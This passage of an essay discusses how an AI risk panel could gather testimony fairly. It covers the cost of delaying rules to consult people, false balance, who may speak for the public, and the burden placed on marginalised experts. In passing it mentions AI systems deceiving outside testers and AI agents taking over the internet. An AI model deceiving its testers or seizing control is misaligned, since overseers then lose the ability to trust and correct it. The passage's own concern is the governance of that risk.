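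A panel trying to hear every side fairly would gather testimony before deciding which dangers to include. It would need to hear from call centre workers, from engineers who have seen AI systems misbehave, and from people who think AI catastrophe is a fantasy. It would then send each of them a short summary of their view to correct. A sceptic would probably remove the word "denier". The signatories of the 2023 open letter might replace "extinction is not a real danger" with a statement that rich white men alone should not decide which threats count as existential.

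The panel would publish its answers to the main objections and say what would change its mind. The sixteen members who put the risk at 15% might say they would lower their estimate to 5% if outside testers could reliably detect when an AI system was deceiving them. The panel would leave the choice between the two views of priority to governments and the people they answer to. Dissenters would get space to explain their views, but no veto over the text.

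The members of the UN's AI panel did not have to endorse every point in its July 2026 report. This let them disagree, but readers also need to know what they disagreed about and why.

### Is there time?

Amodei feared in September 2026 that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Anyone who expects trouble that soon may think there is too little time for all this consultation.

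Whether delaying a rule to consult people is worthwhile depends on how much risk builds up during the delay and how much the consultation improves the rule. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a rule that would halve that chance is ready now. Waiting three months to consult people adds about 0.125 percentage points of risk (a quarter of 0.5). If the consultation leads to a rule that removes 60% of the danger instead of 50%, the risk over the next ten years falls by about one more percentage point, so the delay is worthwhile. But if most of the danger fell within those three months, the government should act at once.

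Governments can often act quickly and still listen, by adopting a temporary rule and consulting people while it is in force. Sometimes listening is itself urgent, as it was the night before the *Challenger* launch.

### Does hearing every side create false balance?

A panel that tried to hear everyone could end up treating cranks as the equals of careful researchers, though a fair hearing can be short. Crawford thinks people do not generally owe it to others to be receptive to what they say. She cites the philosopher Ishani Maitra's example of Zara, who dismisses a newspaper column because the columnist belongs to the Tea Party, a conservative American movement. Zara is prejudiced, but Crawford does not think she wrongs the columnist.

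Crawford notes that jurors have special obligations to a defendant, and a panel that advises governments plausibly owes people more than Zara owes a columnist. The panel could meet this duty by briefly reading every submission, answering the best version of each argument, and referring anyone who later repeats the argument to that answer. The space an argument gets in the final report should depend on the evidence for it. Mbeki gave scientists outside the mainstream far more than such a hearing when he let their views on AIDS guide his policy.

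### Who speaks for the public?

The BRICS leaders asked for more influence on behalf of developing countries, but some governments ignore or silence their own citizens. Carmona discusses the wrong of self-appointed speaking-for, which means speaking on another person's behalf without permission. In her example, a man on a date orders the woman's meal before she can answer the waiter.

A government normally has the authority to state its country's position in a negotiation, but that does not make it a reliable source on what data workers experience. An assessor should ask the workers or their unions. The same caution applies to academics and to campaigners such as the Global Commons Institute, which nobody in India had elected.

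An argument can still be good when the person making it represents nobody. Whether Meyer was right about the inconsistent assumptions on income did not depend on whom he spoke for. The governments of China and Cuba did not let their citizens choose between competing parties, but their objection to unequal values was as strong as Brazil's. An assessor can therefore record a government's statement as the government's own, judge its arguments on their merits, and use surveys and interviews to find out what the public thinks.

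### Who bears the burden of explaining?

If ten organisations each ask the same African researcher for two days of unpaid advice, she loses twenty working days, about a month. This burden grows as assessors take the duty to seek testimony more seriously.

Carmona holds that marginalised people have no duty to educate those with more power. She describes Wendy Sanford, a white American writer who read Black authors partly to avoid burdening her Black friends with her ignorance. An AI panel can also start by reading. Segun and colleagues have already published a survey of the dangers AI poses in Africa, so nobody needs to ask them to list those dangers again. The panel should pay people for anything else it needs from them, and accept it if they refuse.

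Some requests are unfair even if they come with payment. In the film *In the Heat of the Night*, a Black detective, Virgil Tibbs, questions a racist plantation owner, who slaps him. Carmona thinks nobody could fairly ask Tibbs to understand the owner's point of view, because Tibbs would have to adopt a way of seeing the world that denies his own humanity. Similarly, a panel should listen to a data worker without first requiring her to sit down with a manager who holds her in contempt.

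People may also hold back what they know because they expect the audience to misunderstand it, which Kristie Dotson calls testimonial smothering. A panel that receives no complaints from a group therefore cannot assume the group has none. Carmona thinks the more powerful side should make more of the effort, for instance by showing that it already understands something of the speaker's situation. The panel would also have to be able to take evidence in confidence from a junior employee who wants to report a danger at an AI company, because her employer could dismiss her for speaking.
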